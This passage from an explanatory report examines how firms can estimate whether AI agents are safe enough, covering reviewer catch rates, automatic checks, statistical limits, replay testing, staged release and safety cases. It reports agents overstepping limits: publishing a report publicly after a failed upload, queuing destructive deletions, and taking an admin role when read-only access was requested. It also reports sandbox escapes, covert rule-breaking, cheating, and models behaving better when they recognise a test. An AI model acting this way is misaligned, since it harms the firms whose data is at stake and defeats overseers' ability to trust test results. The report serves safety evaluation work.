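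Yan also tested two ways of asking for approval less often. In one, a model reviewed each action and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them, so even a reviewer that recognises every danger can still depend on the person's decision. In the other, participants wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

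### How the automatic check performed

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 planted commands through its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check's performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. If the firm had used both, and either could block a command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six, so those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

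Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use, through the review of flagged sessions described at the start. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An advantage of this comparison is that people were doing their own work. But they chose which method to use, and some may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous jobs, which would make that method look worse than it is. The comparison would also be distorted if the monitoring that selected the sessions flagged more harmless ones under one method than the other. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm.

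An earlier test used 52 overeager actions from real sessions at the company, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic reported in March that the check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands in August. These two results don't show that the check improved, because the earlier sample is so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Real overeager actions may also be harder to recognise than commands designed to look dangerous. A third test, which used simulated attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, provides better evidence of improvement. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check.

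The August experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it published the result to explain a decision it had already made. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database and knew less about which commands were normal. Each tester saw one planted command, and these commands were the kind the automatic check is designed to stop, which may have improved its result. These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the numbers could be quite different at another company. Independent testing has also produced worse results for the automatic check. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one case with a miss rate as high as 81%.

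### What this means for the example firm

A reviewer who stops some dangerous actions allows the agent to attempt them more often:

permitted rate of dangerous actions = permitted rate of losses ÷ (1 − catch rate)

The firm permits one irreversible loss in 5,000,000 tasks. If every dangerous action that gets past the reviewer causes a loss, the agent may attempt one this often:

| Who reviews each action | Catch rate | Permitted rate of dangerous actions |
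|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1 in 5,000,000 tasks |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 in 4,750,000 |
| Paid testers on average | 13.6% | 1 in 4,320,000 |
| People supervising Yan's simulated day | 59.6% | 1 in 2,020,000 |
| Automatic check, on 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 1 in 850,000 |
| Automatic check, on planted commands | 89% | 1 in 550,000 |

If the firm's engineers were as inattentive as the paid testers, they could stop approving commands and the agent would need to be only 16% safer to make up for it. If the automatic check replaced them instead, the firm could use an agent nearly eight times as dangerous.

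Suppose the firm's agents attempt to irreversibly destroy data once in a million tasks, or once every two years. If engineers approve each command and catch the same share of these attempts as the testers did, the firm should expect a loss about every 2.3 years. If the automatic check catches 89% of them, the firm should expect a loss about every 18 years, which is within its limit.

The same multiplication applies to the firm's 10,000 production tasks, if the other tasks can't reach production. The limit on attempted destructive actions rises from 1 in 100,000 tasks to 1 in 86,400 with the testers' catch rate, and to 1 in 11,000 with the check. If engineers could also reverse 90% of whatever the check missed, the limit would rise to 1 in 1,100.

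These figures depend on the planted commands representing the firm's real dangers. If half of the firm's potential irreversible losses came from actions that the check never recognises, such as entering wrong invoice totals, the check's overall catch rate would be 44.5%, and the permitted rate would fall from 1 in 550,000 to about 1 in 2.8 million.

It also assumes that an agent gives up or finds a safe alternative after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked that attempt, but a firm needs to count such episodes from start to finish, including those where a later attempt succeeds.

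Both kinds of review slow the work. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test. If the same rate applied to all the calls the firm's agents make, it would wrongly block about 100,000 a year, or one for every five tasks. Most would need only a retry. If a fifth of the firm's 25 million calls needed a person's approval, and each approval took ten seconds, engineers would spend about 14,000 hours a year on them, the work of roughly seven full-time staff. At the testers' catch rate, these approvals would be expensive and provide very little protection.

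### Is matching an average reviewer enough?

Anthropic writes that it spent months testing whether its check was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This standard requires the check to at least match a person reviewing someone else's commands. Parity with a human engineer is a different standard, because it depends on how often people cause harm themselves.

Comparing an automated check with what users did before is a sensible way to decide whether to change a default setting. Most users will keep the default, and if they were approving nearly everything, a check that blocks most dangerous commands makes them safer. The gain is largest for those who had turned off prompts altogether. At businesses that adopted the check, the people who used it also completed about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may have been more productive to begin with.

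Matching human reviewers is far too weak a standard for deciding whether an agent is aligned enough. A check that caught 14% of dangerous commands would match the average tester, and one that caught 6% would beat a tester who had already seen 50 prompts. The bar would also fall as people became more careless. It also ignores what the agent can reach, so it would be the same for a laptop full of test files and a hospital's records.

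In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Testers in the experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were clicking through routine prompts in unfamiliar code. An engineer about to change her own company's database has a reason to concentrate and knows what the command should look like. The advice is reasonable if she is much more attentive than the testers were. Nobody appears to have published a catch rate for careful reviewers on systems they know, so Anthropic can't yet quantify the difference.

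The advice works only if the firm asks for that attention rarely. In its February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify the tool calls its customers' agents made, and estimated that about 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate the example firm would have 200,000 irreversible calls a year, or eight per working day for each of 100 engineers, assuming 250 working days. Many would be routine, such as emails to customers. Only about 100 tasks a year alter or delete stored production data, and an engineer could read every command in those tasks before it runs. The automatic check should stay on for them too, since the engineer may be tired.

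Asking people to approve a plan is another way to use their attention sparingly, and the 39% rejection rate shows that they do engage with plans. However, users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Approving a plan also can't protect against a step that isn't in it. The developer who lost 48,218 files had asked the agent to rebuild a test copy, and would presumably have approved a plan to do so. Reviewing finished work can stop a bad code change before anyone merges it, but not a command that has already run.

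A firm that wants to rely on its reviewers can measure them the way Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally replacing the text of a harmless prompt with a dangerous command that can't run. The reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. If they catch 95% of the planted commands, the firm can use that figure in the calculation, but at 14% it should set its limits as though nobody were approving the actions.

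## How much evidence would show that an agent meets the bar?

Within a few weeks, a firm can measure how many planted commands its reviewers stop, because it decides how many to plant. The rate of irreversible losses is much harder to measure. The example firm permits one every ten years, so even an agent that exceeds this limit may go years without a loss.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes a loss in a share *p* of its tasks, and tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a loss is

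(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The firm wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean record of that length became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* clean tasks, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is about 3/*n*. For the example firm, which does 500,000 tasks a year, it gives these results:

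| Time without a loss | Tasks | Upper limit on the loss rate | Losses in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 42,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 360 |
| One year | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 30 |
| Ten years | 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 3 |
| 30 years | 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 |

To show that its agents meet the limit of 1 in 5,000,000, the firm would need 15 million tasks without a loss, or 30 years of work. If one loss occurred, it would need about 47 years in total. An agent that only just met the limit would have a 5% chance of completing the 30 years without a loss. An agent ten times safer than the limit would still have about a one-in-four chance of a loss in that time.

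Doing more work doesn't shorten the wait. If a firm does *N* tasks a year and permits one loss in *T* years, its limit is 1 in *N* × *T* tasks. It therefore needs 3 × *N* × *T* clean tasks, and at *N* tasks a year this takes

3*T* years

The time needed to show that an agent meets the limit doesn't depend on how many tasks the firm runs. If only 10,000 of the example firm's tasks a year can reach production, the limit for those tasks loosens to 1 in 100,000, but the firm still needs 30 years to collect the required 300,000 clean production tasks. No firm can show from its own losses alone that it meets a limit like this soon enough for the answer to be useful.

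### Pooling the records of many users

Thirty firms like this one could together collect the same evidence in a year. An agent's developer could collect it faster. GitHub Copilot's coding agent ran 13.5 million sessions in one week of June 2026, and at that rate it would pass 15 million in about eight days.

However, somebody would have to hear about the losses. If users report only some of them, a record with no reported losses gives a weaker limit:

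upper limit = 3 ÷ (number of tasks × share of losses that users report)

If users reported only one in ten losses, Copilot would need 150 million sessions to show that it meets the bar, which would take about 11 weeks. The result would also apply to the average user, who may never give the agent a production password. Outsiders seldom know how many tasks an agent has done, so Pan and colleagues propose public registries that record how many agents are in use and how many task-hours or tool calls they perform.

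### 720 attacks without a success

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, but trials of agents often aren't. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested several agents against prompt injection on Anthropic's behalf. It wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when the automatic check was on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent check on.

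If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But if an agent that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the nine repeats add almost nothing. The test then has only 72 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 4%. The truth probably lies in between. If the outcomes of repeated runs have correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is

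720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, this comes to 131 trials and an upper limit of 2.3%. Writing 720 scenarios and running each one once would have taught Trajectory Labs more about attacks in general, but it would have been much more work.

This difference matters to a firm that faces attacks regularly. If the example firm's agents met 100 attacks of this kind a year, an upper limit of 0.4% would allow up to 0.4 successful attacks a year, and an upper limit of 4% would allow up to four. If every successful attack caused an irreversible loss, the firm could tolerate only one success per 1,000 attacks. To show that its agents met that standard, it would need 3,000 independent attacks without a success.

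The clean result is also weak evidence of how much the check helped. Without it, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them against the model in use might do better.

### The limits engineers found in 1993

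Safety engineers faced the same testing problem long before software agents existed. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that a system meets it would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 3,400 years on 100 machines.

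They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the outputs by majority vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. So engineers would have to test the combined system to find out how often its versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

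For the same reason, we can't multiply an agent's error rate by that of a second copy that checks its work. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks and the copy misses one mistake in 1,000, we can't conclude that a dangerous mistake gets through only once in a million tasks. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

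Littlewood and Strigini, two software reliability researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, which begins with a judgement about how likely each failure rate is and updates it as evidence arrives. If someone starts with no idea of the rate and then sees *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* tasks will also be clean is

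*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

After ten clean years, the example firm could therefore be only 50% sure of another ten. To be 95% sure, it would need 190 clean years.

Nobody has found a way round this arithmetic, but it applies only when the record is all anyone knows about the system. Engineers usually know more, and later work has shown how they can use that knowledge. In 2012 Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed systems in which a simple program backs up a complicated one. The simple program may contain no relevant mistakes at all, and engineers can assign a probability to that.

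Suppose the example firm's engineers are 90% sure that a rule in the storage system makes irreversible deletion impossible. If they are wrong, losses occur at some rate *p*. Each clean task then raises the odds that they are right:

odds after *n* clean tasks = starting odds × e^(*n* × *p*)

The engineers start out 90% sure that the agent meets the bar, which is odds of 9 to 1, and they need odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. The hardest flaw to rule out is one that causes losses only slightly more often than the limit allows, because a worse flaw would show up sooner. Ruling it out would take the firm 3.7 million clean tasks, or 7.5 years instead of 30. If the engineers were 80% sure at the start, it would take about 16 years. At 50% it would take 29, which saves almost no time.

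The starting probability needs to be justified. Engineers can justify a high one for a rule they can specify and test completely, but nobody has comparable grounds for being 90% sure that a language model will never delete a database.

### Replaying past work

Developers can collect evidence faster by having a new model redo work that an older one has already done. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well this method predicts what happens after release. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

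In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used a replay method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. It fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The median error across the models studied was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that much between models, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI also compared the replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts. On the categories where both could make a prediction, the replay was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

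On average, the replay was no more accurate than the much simpler method of assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, though it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favoured the simpler method. The replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Its worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

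Errors like this don't shrink as the replay gets bigger. Suppose a developer replayed 15 million tasks and found no irreversible loss. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 5 million on the rate of such losses, but if the replay could understate that rate 21-fold, the developer could claim only a limit of about 1 in 240,000.

Replays have been far too small to show whether an agent meets the firm's limit. OpenAI writes that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If one message corresponds to one task, a type of loss slightly rarer than that could happen about 2.5 times a year at the example firm, 25 times as often as the owners accept. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

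Replays also can't run an untested agent on live systems, so another model simulates the results of tool calls, as in the Astra replay. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had little information, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only connections to other services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

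A simulated session can be realistic even when the consequences of its commands are not. Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer-service agents in simulated conversations, and can run 100 of them in under ten minutes. At that speed, one process could run 15 million in less than three years, and several could run at once. But *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes Nubank's system, explains that the system makes up the response of any tool that would change something, so it doesn't test the lasting effects that concern the owners of a production database.

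Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the replay correctly identified which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. No similar test exists for agents.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

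In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to estimate the rates of failures rarer than any they had observed. A model has some probability of misbehaving on every request, even one it handled well when tested. Researchers can often calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the failure to happen. To estimate rarer failures, they look at how the highest probability in a sample of requests rises as the sample grows.

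Jones and colleagues found that the rise follows a regular pattern. If *P* is the highest probability among *n* requests, then

−log(−log *P*)

increases roughly in a straight line with log *n*. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing misbehaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a fall of a third. After another hundredfold increase it should fall by a third again, to about 2.7, so the worst of a million requests would have a chance of about 1 in 460.

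"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports forecasts that held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing to seek power. At that ratio, 15,000 tests could support a forecast for 15 million tasks. But the method assumes that the pattern found in testing continues, and some dangers show no early signs. If none of the test folders contains a link to live files, for example, the results won't show how an agent would handle one. It is also much harder to assign a probability to a task of 50 tool calls than to a single answer.

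Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for having done so. If an irreversible loss can happen only in one particular situation, and that situation comes up in 1 in 1,000 tasks, the firm's limit within it is

(1 in 5,000,000) ÷ (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 5,000

The firm can show this with 15,000 clean tests instead of 15 million, but only if it has identified every situation in which a loss could happen and knows how common each one is. Williams and colleagues warn that even this approach would miss dangers that come with a new ability, because old conversations may never trigger them.

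### Counting near misses

A firm can also count attempts at dangerous actions, including those that a safeguard stopped, which would not appear in a count of losses. At Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. On another occasion, when asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped both actions.

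If the firm knows how many attempts its safeguards stop, it can set a limit on attempts instead of losses. Attempts may happen more often than losses, so the firm needs less time to show that they are rare enough:

clean years needed = 3*T* × (1 − catch rate) × share that nobody can undo

Here a clean year is one in which the agent never attempts to destroy data irreversibly, whether or not a safeguard stops it. If the automatic check catches 89% of these attempts, as it did with planted commands, the firm needs 3.3 clean years instead of 30. If engineers can also reverse 90% of what the check misses, it needs about four clean months.

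The firm would have to verify these safeguards too, but it can do that deliberately, in a test copy. Thirty practice restores without a failure show that restoring fails less than 10% of the time, and 300 show that it fails less than 1% of the time. The practice restores have to resemble real accidents, including ones in which the agent has damaged the backup. Confidence also falls when a conclusion depends on several results. If two results each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

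A bad agent would be quick to detect. If the check and the engineers together recorded two attempts a year, an 89% catch rate would imply 0.22 losses a year before any recovery, more than twice the limit.

However, someone has to sort the relevant near misses from the rest. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, the check blocks an action in about 10% of sessions. At that rate, the example firm would see blocks in 50,000 tasks a year, and most of those blocks would presumably be unrelated to lost data. The count also leaves out actions that nobody recognises as dangerous, such as entering the wrong total on an invoice.

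### Releasing an agent in stages

A firm with little evidence can still limit its risk while it collects more. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a loss a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, but only a 50% chance for the next 10,000. Each stage of deployment should therefore involve few tasks compared with the number already completed, unless the firm has other reasons for confidence.

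Staged release can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited group of staff. They saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

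By November, OpenAI had made staged safety reviews a general rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

This approach works well for failures that are frequent or repairable. It can't rule out a loss that happens once in five million tasks, because the agent will usually pass every early stage without causing one. Small stages mainly help with that kind of loss by exposing fewer databases to it.

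### When evidence expires

All these methods assume that the agent stays the same while the firm collects evidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. If the example firm changed models every three months, each version would complete about 125,000 tasks. A clean record over those tasks would support an upper limit of 1 in 42,000, which is 120 times too high.

Test results can be outdated by the time they are published. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its check the week before, and that this could change the results.

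A firm can use some of its evidence about the old version to assess the new one. For example, it could count each old task as a tenth of a new one, so five million clean tasks on the old version would count as 500,000 on the new one. But that fraction is a judgement about how similar the versions are, and the firm would need to test the new version to defend it.

Other changes have the same effect. If an agent gains a tool that can delete storage, its previous tasks provide no evidence of how it will use that tool. A clean record on tasks that take 50 tool calls is weak evidence about tasks that take 1,000, as OpenAI found when its long-running model failed in new ways. Some agents also change their own instructions between tasks, and under Pan and colleagues' rule, each lasting change calls for retesting.

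Misbehaviour rates can drift even when the model doesn't change. Williams and colleagues compared rates in different weeks of the same model's release and found that the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions during that time, and users may have asked for different things.

Evidence about a simple safeguard still applies when the model changes, but a more capable agent may find a way around the safeguard. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the environment where it trains new models.

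### Safety cases

Since no single method can establish a rate of 1 in 5 million, a firm has to combine several kinds of evidence and explain why they are enough together. Safety engineers call such a written argument a safety case. It sets out why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting, with evidence for each step. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems now use them too.

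*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release. It did not propose this for firms that build products on those models. Anthropic has published sketches of such safety arguments and expects a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a full argument would conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, although Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably not possible.

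Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. The AI versions are mostly arguments, made at release, that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights provide only part of the evidence.

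They also object to safety cases that put evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. One published example does this for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A bad safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt has similarly argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

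These criticisms came before AI developers had much practice with safety cases, and OpenAI has since adopted some of the habits that Feakins and colleagues recommend. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI aspires to bring this documentation up to the standard of a safety case, but doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

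卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a discovery such as a security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

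A customer still needs its own case, because the developer doesn't know what the customer's agents can reach. The example firm's might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Only 10,000 tasks a year can reach production | A search of the agents' machines for passwords, and blocked connections | A new tool or cloud account |
| Agents try to destroy production data in fewer than 1 in 1,100 of those tasks | 3,300 production tasks, about four months' work, without an attempt | A new model or longer tasks |
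| The automatic check stops 89% of attempts | Planted commands that can't run | A new version of the check |
| Engineers can undo 90% of the rest | 30 practice restores without a failure | A new database or backup system |

Multiplied together, these figures give the limit of 0.1 losses a year:

10,000 × (1 ÷ 1,100) × 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1

The firm could collect this evidence in about four months. To satisfy Feakins and colleagues, it would also have to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, for example why the planted commands resemble its agents' real mistakes. It could also borrow OpenAI's idea of a written dissent. The dissenter might start with the invoices, because an error that nobody notices would not count against any of the four claims.

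## Can a failure rate describe an agent with aims of its own?

Most of the evidence in the example firm's safety case comes from watching how its agents behave and assuming that behavior will continue. A failure rate predicts future harm only if failures in use arise as they did in testing. That holds for a valve, which can't tell a test from an emergency, but an agent sometimes can. If it behaves better when it believes someone is watching, or worse when more is at stake, its test record makes it look safer than it is.

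### Two agents with the same number of failures

Suppose the firm tests two agents on copies of a full year's 500,000 tasks, and each fails ten of them. One agent fails at random. The other fails only on the 100 tasks a year that alter or delete stored production data. As before, a repairable failure costs $1,000 and an irreversible loss costs $1 million. To keep the sums simple, suppose that any failure on one of those 100 tasks destroys data for good. If both agents go on to behave in use as they did in the tests, the firm can expect this:

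| | Fails at random | Fails only on the 100 critical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Irreversible losses per year | 10 × 100 ÷ 500,000 = 0.002 | 10 |
| Expected cost per year | $10,000 + $2,000 = $12,000 | $10 million |

Both agents fail once in 50,000 tasks. The random agent would destroy data about once in 500 years, well within the owners' limit of once in ten years. The selective agent would destroy data ten times a year, at a cost equal to the value of all the work the firm's agents do.

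A careful tester would notice that all ten of the selective agent's failures fell on the same 100 tasks, and the firm could keep the agent off those tasks. But suppose this agent can tell a copied database from a live one and fails only on the live one. It would then pass all 500,000 tests, and the firm would choose it over the random agent because of its perfect score.

If an agent never fails when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real work for a test, then

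failure rate in use = failure rate in tests ÷ (1 − share of tests it recognises)

If an agent recognises 90% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises, it fails ten times as often in use as it does in testing. The rule of three needs the same correction, because only the unrecognised tests are evidence of how the agent behaves in use. If the agent recognises every test, no number of clean results can show that it is reliable in use.

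### How agents behave when they suspect a test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then trained the models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

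However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that it caused part of the roughly thirtyfold fall. In a related experiment, they gave a model a hidden goal and then applied the same training. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

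Those models are now old, and newer ones show signs of test awareness more often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Anthropic looks for signs of test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator reads a model's internal activity during an audit and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped something the model did. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card doesn't report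 whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

An informal experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only slightly, from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative.

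The same post suggests how this could distort a comparison between models. On traps built to detect cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with accidental flaws in its scoring, and peralice thought it lied and exaggerated about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, much of Fable 5.2's advantage came from recognising the traps.

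This raises a doubt about Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, in which the escape rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Test awareness probably doesn't explain most of that drop, because Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. This is only a rough check, since the awareness scores come from different tests.

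### When a test makes an agent look worse

Test awareness can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with the models' behaviour in similar situations during real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

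The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their guesses about the test's purpose mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

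A firm therefore can't correct for test awareness by multiplying every failure rate by a safety factor, because the error may go in either direction. Even removing the awareness doesn't give a clear answer. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, rose modestly. That might mean the model would behave worse in real use. But noticing that a request looks staged may also help the model recognise harmful requests, in which case suppressing the awareness removes an ability it would have in real use.

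Hsu and Arnesen's result is reassuring in one respect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. So a test can rank models correctly even if the failure rates it gives are wrong. The ranking helps a firm choose between two agents but doesn't show whether either one meets a limit of 1 in 5,000,000.

### What developers reported during 2026

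None of these results shows that an agent has aims of its own. An agent might behave differently in a test because it has misunderstood the situation, or because training rewarded it for pleasing graders. Researchers use the word "scheming" for a narrower case, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

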